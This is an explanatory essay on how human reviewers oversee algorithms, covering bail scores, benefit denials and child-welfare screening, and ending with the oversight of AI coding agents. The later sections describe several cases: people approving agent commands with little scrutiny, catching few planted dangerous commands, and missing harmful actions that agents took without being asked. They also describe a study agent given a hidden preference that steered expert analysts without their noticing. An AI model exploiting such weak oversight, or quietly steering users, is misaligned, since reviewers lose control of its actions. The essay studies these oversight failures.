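UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Perhaps almost all of those denials were wrong, new documents arrived in almost every case, or the company gives in to nearly anyone who appeals, much as Judge Daugherty approved nearly every disability claim. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, described the financial logic to ProPublica, saying an insurer could "deny them all and see which ones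 come back on appeal".

NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's study, and insurers overturned 97 percent of its denials on appeal. The study covers decisions about whether to admit a patient, while nH Predict forecasts how long the patient will stay, so the 97 percent rate doesn't confirm the lawsuit's 90 percent figure.

### The inspector general's sample of denials

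Estimating how many denials are wrong requires examining a random sample that includes denials nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this for 15 of the largest insurers. Investigators drew 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from a single week in June 2019, then removed 70 that did not qualify. Coding experts checked the files against Medicare's rules. Where the dispute was medical, a doctor reviewed the records, and investigators counted the care as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

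The investigators estimated that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have approved the care. Of the denied payment requests, 18 percent met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules.

Some insurers added their own requirements. One refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Others asked for documents they already had, which weakens the argument that successful appeals mostly reflect missing paperwork. Many of the wrongful payment denials happened because staff overlooked something in the file or because software had a programming error. One such error may have affected 163 other payment requests.

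The 13 percent and 80 percent figures could both be accurate. If 130 of 1,000 denials were wrong and those included all 93 that insurers changed, only 37 wrong denials would remain among the other 907. Patients would then have been remarkably good at choosing which denials to appeal. More likely, many of the 93 were correct based on the original file, and new documents changed the result.

In 2019, appeals corrected at most a little under half of wrongful denials. Patients appealed only 7.5 percent of denials that year, and appeals changed about 6 percent of all denials, compared with the 13 percent that were wrongful. The true share is lower because this calculation counts every successful appeal as the correction of a wrongful denial. Using the 9.3 percent of denials changed on appeal in 2024 would raise the result to about 71 percent, but it would mix figures from different years.

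The two sources also measure different things. The inspector general's reviewers used the records insurers already had, while appeals can bring in new ones. The 15 insurers in that review covered nearly 80 percent of Medicare Advantage members, and the KFF figures cover the whole programme. Investigators could not tell whether some denials broke the rules, because federal guidance was unclear about which extra requirements insurers could impose. Regulators have since changed those rules.

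### Rules that require a clinician's decision

Cigna used PxDx for years while many states already required a doctor to review medical denials. A former executive who helped design PxDx told ProPublica that the team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but Cigna's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible. These rules did not guarantee that a doctor would read the file, since a signature can make a denial appear to comply.

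California has since made its law more explicit. The Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health plans from letting an AI tool deny care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a licensed clinician to make that decision. Federal rules require every Medicare Advantage insurer to have a medical director responsible for the clinical accuracy of such decisions. In February 2024, federal officials told these insurers they may not end nursing care solely because software has predicted how long a patient will stay.

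Since 2024, another federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare. The denial rate rose from 6.4 percent in 2023 to 7.7 percent in 2024, and insurers still overturned about four in five appealed denials. The denial rate might have fallen if the rule had prevented many wrongful denials, so these figures are weak evidence against a large improvement. They cannot isolate the rule's effect, partly because some insurers also changed which treatments need approval, and they do not measure how carefully doctors read the files.

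Since 2026, insurers have also had to publish the shares of requests that they approve, deny, and approve after an appeal. Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers that lose too many appeals, but an insurer could avoid the penalty by rejecting more appeals. Yaver suggests requiring insurers to give a reason each time they reverse a denial. Regulators could then see how many denials were wrong from the start and how many were reversed because of a new document or a change in the patient's condition.

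## Officials and judges who are given an algorithm's score

Many public officials see an algorithm's score or recommendation when they decide cases and are free to depart from it. How often they do varies widely.

| Who decides | What the algorithm supplies | How often they depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Job-centre clerks, Poland | Profile of an unemployed person | 0.58% |
| Prison staff, Catalonia | Risk level of a prisoner | 3.2% |
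| Police, Spain | Risk level of a domestic-violence victim | about 5% |
| Bail judges, a mid-Atlantic US city | Release or detain | 18% |
| Bail judge, Dane County, Wisconsin | Release with or without cash bail | 24.5% |
| Child-welfare screeners, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Label calling for an investigation | 34% |
| Bail judges, four Utah counties | Release without cash bail, or not | 51.7% |
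| Median bail judge, Kentucky | Release without money bail | about two thirds |

The first three rows measure changes to the score itself, and the others measure decisions that differed from a recommendation. An official who doubts a score can leave it unchanged and base the decision on other grounds, so the first three rates may understate disagreement. Most of these tools are simple by current standards. The tool in the Wisconsin and Utah rows, for example, adds up points for a person's age and eight facts about their criminal record.

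### Job centres, prisons and police in Poland and Spain

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Software calculated the profile, and a clerk could change it. Clerks did so in 0.58 percent of cases, according to official data published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Explanations at the time for why they so rarely changed it included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the rules on profiling data belonged in a statute, not a ministerial order, and the government ended the system in 2019.

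Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks such as whether a prisoner will commit another violent crime. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported the 3.2 percent figure in 2021. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, questioned the tool's reliability in 2024, based on interviews and public data.

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Eticas reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic score in about 95 percent of cases. Officers could raise the score but not lower it, so the 95 percent includes any scores they thought were too high. In 2024 *The New York Times* described a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, 55 of whom had been scored as negligible or low risk. The 55 out of 98 is not an error rate, because most women in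 the system have low scores and even a good tool would miss some killings. VioGén 2, which came into use in 2025, removed the lowest risk category.

None of these three rates can tell us whether staff were deferring, because nobody recorded what they would have decided without the score.

### Kentucky's bail reform

Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky could already ask for a defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high). A law that took effect that month recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail before trial. A court officer described each case by phone, and the judge decided within minutes. To reject the recommendation, the judge only had to give a reason as short as "flight risk" (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

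About 90 percent of cases qualified for the law's recommendation, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 percent. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal advocacy group.

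Yet the recommendation strongly influenced judges, so a high override rate does not mean that reviewers ignore the algorithm. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. The reform raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 percent. Judges still required money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it, even though the reform had increased lenient decisions by about half.

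Part of this effect could have come from the risk levels, which judges now had to consider. Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk levels by comparing defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, at 13 and 14 points. Being on the moderate side raised the chance of lenient bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 after it. The extra 6.2 percentage points are an increase of about 40 percent, since 16 percent of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail. Judges had probably not consulted the risk level in some cases before the law. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised the chance of lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in these marginal cases.

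Her explanation is that a recommendation changes who gets the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point to the legislature's advice. The results fit this account, but judges may have followed the recommendation simply because it was in a statute. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), which covers judges facing competitive elections, offers some support for the role of blame. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Soon after the vote, they returned to their usual rate. The share of defendants who missed court or were rearrested hardly changed.

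The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of Kentucky's initial rise in release without money bail had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," said Megan Stevenson, a law professor who had studied the reform.

### Hiding the score at random

A judge who accepts a recommendation may be deferring to it or may simply agree with it. Two field trials of the Public Safety Assessment separated deference from agreement by showing judges the score in only about half of the cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court employee numbered cases as they came in, and the numbers determined which ones included the score, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The Wisconsin figures below come from interim data in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), and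 the Utah figures come from Imai, Shin and colleagues' *Triage Score* (2026).

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation, score hidden | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation, score shown | 24.5% | 51.7% |
| Difference in percentage points | 5.6 | 6.0 |

The Dane County judge reached the recommended result in about 70 percent of cases when the score was hidden. Showing the score raised that to about 75 percent. Someone who knew only the second figure could easily mistake most of the agreement for deference. The two override rates also differ widely, although the effect of seeing the score was almost the same.

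The judges departed from the tool's recommendations in opposite directions. In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail less often than the tool recommended it. In Utah, judges who saw the score required cash bail in 72 percent of the cases where the tool recommended release without it.

Utah's judges made these decisions online, using only the file and with no lawyer present, much as they review search warrants. They approve almost every warrant the police request, but they rejected most of these recommendations for release. Working alone from a file therefore does not make judges accept whatever request or recommendation it contains. They may trust a police officer's sworn statement, which both kinds of file contain, more than they trust a score.

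Any organisation whose staff review AI outputs could run the same test by withholding the output in a random sample of cases.

### Whether the overrides were right

Accuracy is harder to measure in bail cases. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can see whether that person would have come to court. Randomising whether the judge sees the score partly solves this problem. Suppose each half of a trial includes 100 people who would miss court if released without cash bail. Nobody knows the actual number, but it should be about the same in both halves. If 60 of them were released without cash bail and missed court when the score was hidden, and 50 when it was shown, the score led the judge to demand cash bail from ten more of them. Comparing how many people in each half were released without cash bail and did come to court shows whether the judge also demanded cash from more people unnecessarily.

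Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement on either count. They also estimated that if the tool had decided alone, it would have made more mistakes than the judge about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mostly by requiring cash bail unnecessarily.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a mid-Atlantic city, where the judges rejected 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

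A strict judge releases fewer defendants, so fewer of them will miss court or get rearrested, whatever the judge's skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how the 80 percent with the lowest scores would have behaved. The judge had detained some of those people, but the court assigned cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from other judges' decisions.

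On average, the judges' departures from the algorithm raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The bad judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for an employer to identify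 the best 10 percent and keep only them.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the algorithm beats the judge because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so only the ranking of defendants mattered. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, which also depend on the tool's cut-off, and a tool can rank people well but have its cut-off in the wrong place. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while the judge, without seeing the recommendation, imposed it in a quarter.

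### Child-welfare screeners and the faulty scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania came close to a test in which errors are planted on purpose. In Allegheny County, call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases also carried a "mandatory" label, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Some of the scores later turned out to be wrong because database queries had returned zeros in error.

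De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners had done. Screeners sent for investigation 66 percent of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those given the label by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time they rejected a label.

They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 percent of the underestimated ones for investigation, and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones they looked into, and for 15 percent of the rest.

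The screeners hadn't ignored the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71 percent. They may never have noticed that a score was wrong. But their own view of a case would still tend to be closer to the correct score, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still had the correct information. The effect on the family is the same whether the screener spotted the error or just judged the case independently.

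De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that learning the job before the tool arrived also helped the screeners. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. The 43 percent is not a true catch rate, because the faults were often small and did not occur at random, and a corrected score is still a prediction, though a better one.

### When deferring is right

Suppose an algorithm answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95 percent of the time and the reviewer 85 percent, and that their errors are independent. In 2,000 cases, their answers would divide like this:

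| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 1,615 | 85 |
| Reviewer wrong | 285 | 15 |

The reviewer and the algorithm disagree in 285 + 85 = 370 cases, and the reviewer is right in 85 of them, or 23 percent. A reviewer who always kept their own answer would make 300 mistakes, compared with 100 for one who always accepted the algorithm's.

In general, if the algorithm is right with probability *a* and the reviewer with probability *h*, the reviewer's share of the disagreements is:

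**h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]**

The reviewer is right in more than half of the disagreements only if *h* is larger than *a*. This remains true if their errors are not independent. In the best case for the reviewer, the two never make the same mistake, so the reviewer is right in all 100 cases where the algorithm is wrong, and the algorithm is right in all 300 where the reviewer is wrong. The reviewer is then right in only 25 percent of the disagreements. If they tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they read the same file, that share falls below 23 percent.

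Two things can still justify an override. One is that one kind of mistake can do more harm than the other. A reviewer with a 23 percent chance of being right should override if wrongly accepting the algorithm's answer would do more than about 3.4 times as much harm (285 ÷ 85) as wrongly rejecting it. A police officer who suspects that a VioGén score is too low may be in this position, since unnecessary protection does far less harm than a death.

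The other is information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose that in 100 of the 2,000 cases the reviewer knows something important that isn't in the data, such as what a caller said. In those cases the reviewer is right 90 percent of the time and the algorithm only 60 percent. Across all 2,000 cases, the reviewer's accuracy is still 85 percent and the algorithm's is still 95 percent. If their errors are independent within the group of 100, they disagree in 42 cases, and the reviewer is right in 36 of those, or 86 percent. A reviewer who overrides the algorithm only in those 42 cases cuts total mistakes from 100 to 70.

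That reviewer is doing the job well, despite changing only 2.1 percent of all decisions and catching 36 of the algorithm's 100 errors. That 2.1 percent override rate is between those of the Polish clerks and the Catalan prison staff.

The benefit depends on recognising the right cases. For every 100 ordinary cases in which the reviewer wrongly believes they know better, they add about 12 mistakes, so about 250 such cases would cancel the gain. The weaker bail judges seem to have had this problem. Much of their extra information was not useful.

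Bail tools are far less than 95 percent accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to someone who goes on to offend or miss court than to someone who doesn't. Tossing a coin would give a value of 0.5. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports a review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The argument for deferring to such a tool depends on how poorly judges predict the same outcomes, which has to be measured in each jurisdiction.

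### What many studies show together

The largest summary of experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone in 2024, combined 106 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better, while the combination tended to beat both when the person was better. Losses were more common in tasks that involved making a decision, and gains were more common in tasks that involved creating something.

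This fits the calculation above. A person who is less accurate than the AI overall needs to know exactly when to overrule it, and most people in the experiments apparently did not. But many experiments gave the person and the AI the same information, which removes the person's main advantage. The Allegheny screeners had more information than the algorithm.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on courts and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. One meta-analysis they cite combined 22 observational studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, participants who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools, and in one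 study of sentencing the tool's influence shrank over time.

The evidence is about judges, overwhelmingly in the United States. A judge is used to deciding alone and can usually reject a score by giving a short reason. A job-centre clerk has a supervisor and may have much less training, so the judges' behaviour doesn't show that clerks would also resist an algorithm. Calling the effect "modest" can also mislead, because in Kentucky the recommendation changed many bail decisions even though the overall release rate barely moved.

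### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, policies and other official documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches fail.

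The first problem is that people cannot oversee algorithms as the rules require. They accept bad recommendations and reject good ones, and training and explanations don't reliably fix this. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

The second is that the rules make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm's accuracy to justify adopting it, then point to the human reviewer when someone objects. If something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame. After a faulty facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

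Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not fix its faults.

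The first half of this objection is too strong. Judges often treat evidence as relevant but not decisive, and such evidence can still change the outcome of a close case. The second half is harder to answer, because a judge who receives only a score and a general warning cannot tell which scores are wrong.

The evidence on whether people can oversee algorithms is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. The Allegheny screeners corrected many faulty scores, as he acknowledges, and a tenth of the bail judges improved on the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges do not rely too heavily on scores, which is evidence against automation bias in court but not against Green's other claim, that judges mostly override scores in the wrong cases. Crootof, Kaminski and Price add that a human in the loop can serve purposes besides correcting errors, such as explaining a decision or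 treating the person affected with dignity. Those purposes may justify keeping a human involved, but serving them does not make an inaccurate tool safe.

Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public must be able to review this justification, and the agency could not use the tool until the justification was approved. An agency with results like Allegheny's could present them as evidence. Green does not want agencies to remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

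## People who approve the work of AI agents

A bail judge uses a risk score for one decision, but a person supervising an AI agent may have to approve dozens of steps in one sitting as the agent searches files, writes code and runs it. The supervisor reviews each step without an opposing side to argue against approving it.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and this request is called a permission prompt (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Manual mode was the default on every plan until August 2026. Suppose a developer asks the agent to free some disk space, and the agent finds a folder of old files. The agent shows the command that would delete the folder and waits for the developer to approve the command, refuse it, or tell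 the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93 percent. If both figures measure the same thing, the override rate fell from 7 to 3 percent. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have paid less attention.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about 48 percent of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let almost any command run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

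Users reject an agent's proposals much more often when it presents a whole plan. In Plan Mode, the agent describes everything it intends to do before it starts, and the user can edit, approve or reject the plan. Users reject 39 percent of plans. Anthropic thinks people most want to use their judgment on the overall strategy.

That may be true, but a plan also gives the user more to object to. Suppose a plan contains 16 separate choices, and the user has a 3 percent chance of objecting to each. The chance of no objection is 0.97^16, or about 61 percent, so the user would reject about 39 percent of plans without examining any single choice more closely than an ordinary command. Some users probably also reject a plan to add a detail they forgot to mention. The gap between 3 and 39 percent is good evidence that users don't accept everything, but weaker evidence that they read plans more carefully.

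### A planted dangerous command

Approval rates don't show how many errors people catch, so Anthropic measured the catch rate with a seeded error. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text, so approving the prompt did no damage.

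| Prompt | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Planted dangerous command, all testers | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Planted dangerous command, early in a session | about 17% |
| Planted dangerous command, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| All prompts in normal use of Claude Code | 3% |

A catch rate means little without the false-overturn rate, and Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused safe commands. If they refused about 3 percent of them, the rate at which ordinary users refuse commands in general, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command, so some of them were evidently reading the commands. But after 50 prompts, they refused it only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse commands in general.

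The researchers knew which request was wrong, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent is a kind of evidence that the study of Israeli parole judges could not provide. But people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so part of the fall could come from differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who did not. A stronger test would fix the length of every session and place the command at a random position.

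Users refuse 3 percent of prompts in normal work. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6 percent of those. Out of a million commands, they would refuse about 30,000, and only 136 of those, fewer than one in 200, would be dangerous. The rest would mostly be commands the user disliked for some other reason, so a company's refusal rate could rise or fall by half without any change in safety.

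Anthropic published the test to justify a product change. From August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans use an automatic check by default, so software instead of the user approves or blocks most commands. The company had an interest in showing that people catch few of the planted commands, and it chose those commands and the setting.

The testers also weren't working on their own code. A developer who could lose a month of work has more reason to read a command than someone in a practice environment. But the testers knew they were being observed, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted command was meant to be obvious. The test can't show whether these factors outweighed the low stakes. The 13.6 percent figure is best read as a result for people with little at stake.

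Some harmful commands get past people in real work. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Flagged sessions are unusual, so this is far higher than the rate for all sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to running systems.

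### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Most commands are harmless, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

One reason is that a warning sign is more often a false alarm when danger is rare. For example, an unfamiliar file name might appear in 80 percent of dangerous commands and 5 percent of safe ones.

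| Dangerous commands per 1,000 | Dangerous commands with the sign | Safe commands with the sign | Chance that a command with the sign is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |

A developer who refuses a command whenever it is more likely to be dangerous than safe will refuse commands with this sign in the first row and approve them in the second. The catch rate falls from 80 percent to zero, although the developer sees the sign equally well in both. Approving them in the second row is reasonable if refusing a safe command and approving a dangerous one do similar harm. Once approving a dangerous command does more than about 62 times as much harm as refusing a safe one (50 ÷ 0.8), the developer should refuse commands with the sign in both rows.

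People also search less when they seldom find anything. If reading a command properly takes ten seconds and one command in ten is dangerous, a developer spends 100 seconds reading for each dangerous command. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, that rises to almost three hours, and the developer gets little practice in recognising dangerous commands.

A better agent can therefore make its reviewer worse at catching dangerous commands. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 commands are dangerous and the reviewer catches half, so five get through. After the agent improves, one in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches 14 percent. The user is safer, because fewer than one dangerous command per 1,000 now gets through. But the reviewer used to stop five dangerous commands per 1,000 reviewed and now stops about one per 7,000. If the agent later gets worse in some new way, the organisation can't assume the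 reviewer will catch half of the dangerous commands again.

Airport security has the same problem. The US agency that screens passengers projects pictures of weapons onto the X-ray images of real bags (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). This measures how many weapons staff catch, and it also makes finding one more common. A test that plants many errors in a short time will overstate the share of errors a reviewer catches on a normal day. Anthropic's test avoided this by planting only one error per session.

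### An agent with a coin-flip preference

A seeded error has to be clearly wrong, but much expert work consists of choices between reasonable options. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) describes a way to measure deference in such choices.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), 50 analysts studied a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advice service. Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour, estimated how much the service had helped farms, and recommended expanding or ending it. The analysts had to make four choices about method, such as whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent, and whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight.

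For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch sides if the data clearly went against it. The analysts chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time.

Neither option is wrong, but this figure is still meaningful because a coin flip decided which option each analyst's agent favoured. Suppose 80 percent of analysts would choose crops per hectare if left alone. Half of them get an agent that favours it, and the other half get an agent that favours crops per dollar. If everyone ignored the agent, 80 percent of the first half and 20 percent of the second half would agree with it, which averages 50 percent. The average would be the same whatever the analysts preferred. Agreement above 50 percent therefore has to come from the agent or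 from chance, and chance is very unlikely to explain 86 percent here.

The agent had more influence than one might infer from comparing 86 percent with 50 percent. When the agent favoured an option, about 86 percent of analysts chose it, and when it favoured the alternative, about 14 percent did. Unless some analysts deliberately chose against the agent, this difference of 72 percentage points means that its preference determined about 72 percent of the choices. In the other 28 percent, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured.

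Showing a risk score to the Wisconsin bail judge changed agreement by only about six points. That trial compared a recommendation with none, while every analyst had an agent arguing for one side or the other. Halving the analysts' 72 points roughly estimates the effect compared with no advice, and 36 is still far more than six. The judge also had a settled way of deciding familiar cases, whereas the analysts were new to farming data and the agent did much of the work.

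In 77 percent of the choices, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Anchoring, which also affects judges, probably contributed, but the agent supplied arguments as well as a starting point.

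The coin flips had a smaller, statistically insignificant direct effect on the final recommendation. However, the four earlier preferences alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. If it is right, a manager who reviews only the final recommendation, however carefully, may be reviewing something the agent had mostly settled earlier.

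### What the analysts said about their choices

When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 15 percent does not show that the other analysts were unaware of its influence. Someone asked to justify a statistical method will naturally discuss the method, just as a judge who accepts a lawyer's argument may repeat it without naming the lawyer. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply deferred. Either way, a written explanation is poor evidence of independent judgment, because most of these analysts could give good reasons for a choice that a coin had largely determined.

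An appeals court reviewing for abuse of discretion would uphold any of these choices, since both options were acceptable. The problem arises when an organisation wants a second opinion and gets the agent's opinion twice. This problem can grow if many people use the same agent. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Fifty teams using it independently could then reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation.

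The trial was limited to one task with invented data, and the agent had instructions to take a side. Almost a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan publicly only after 17 of the 50 had started. Because of these limits, 86 percent is not a reliable estimate for other work, but they are unlikely to fully explain such a large effect.

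An analyst could also reasonably follow the agent, accepting some unexamined preferences in return for far fewer serious mistakes. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without it. It's unclear whether the researchers assigned people to the two conditions at random, so part of the gap could come from differences between the groups.

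Expertise seems to help more against errors than against one-sided advice. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but they finished less of the test. In the coin-flip trial, experience did not reliably protect the analysts from one-sided advice. An expert can recognise an invalid method, but that skill doesn't help when both methods are valid. The comparison is tentative because Iqbal's study was so small.

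### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can easily give up an early opinion, so having them commit to an answer before they see the machine's may not be enough. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first, or give the best argument for each option. In their study, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with about 7 percent when it agreed.

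Having physicians judge first did not help in a trial with 48 physicians, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, which is another reason for doubt. Judging first can protect a reviewer from anchoring, but the reviewer still has to decide what to do when the AI disagrees. Someone who thinks the AI is usually right will defer to it. As the calculations for risk scores showed, deferring may even be correct if the AI is more accurate and the reviewer has no extra information.

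Recording the reviewer's first answer is still useful as a measurement. Suppose the reviewer's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong in 50 test cases, and the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 30 of them. The reviewer knew enough to catch all 50 errors but caught only 20. Without the first answers, a manager would see a catch rate of 40 percent and might order more training in the subject, when the reviewer's difficulty was knowing when to keep their first answer.

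Reviewers may also need a way to say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to that advice almost never declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but were nearly twice as confident.

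The low accuracy comes from the choice of questions, so it can't be generalised to all AI advice. The loss of doubt matters more for human oversight, because an unsure reviewer should pass a case to someone else. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people follow the advice less and decline to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people who had no AI. Many reviewers of agents have the opposite incentive, since a refusal holds up their own work and an approval usually has no downside for them.

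### Developers who doubled their output

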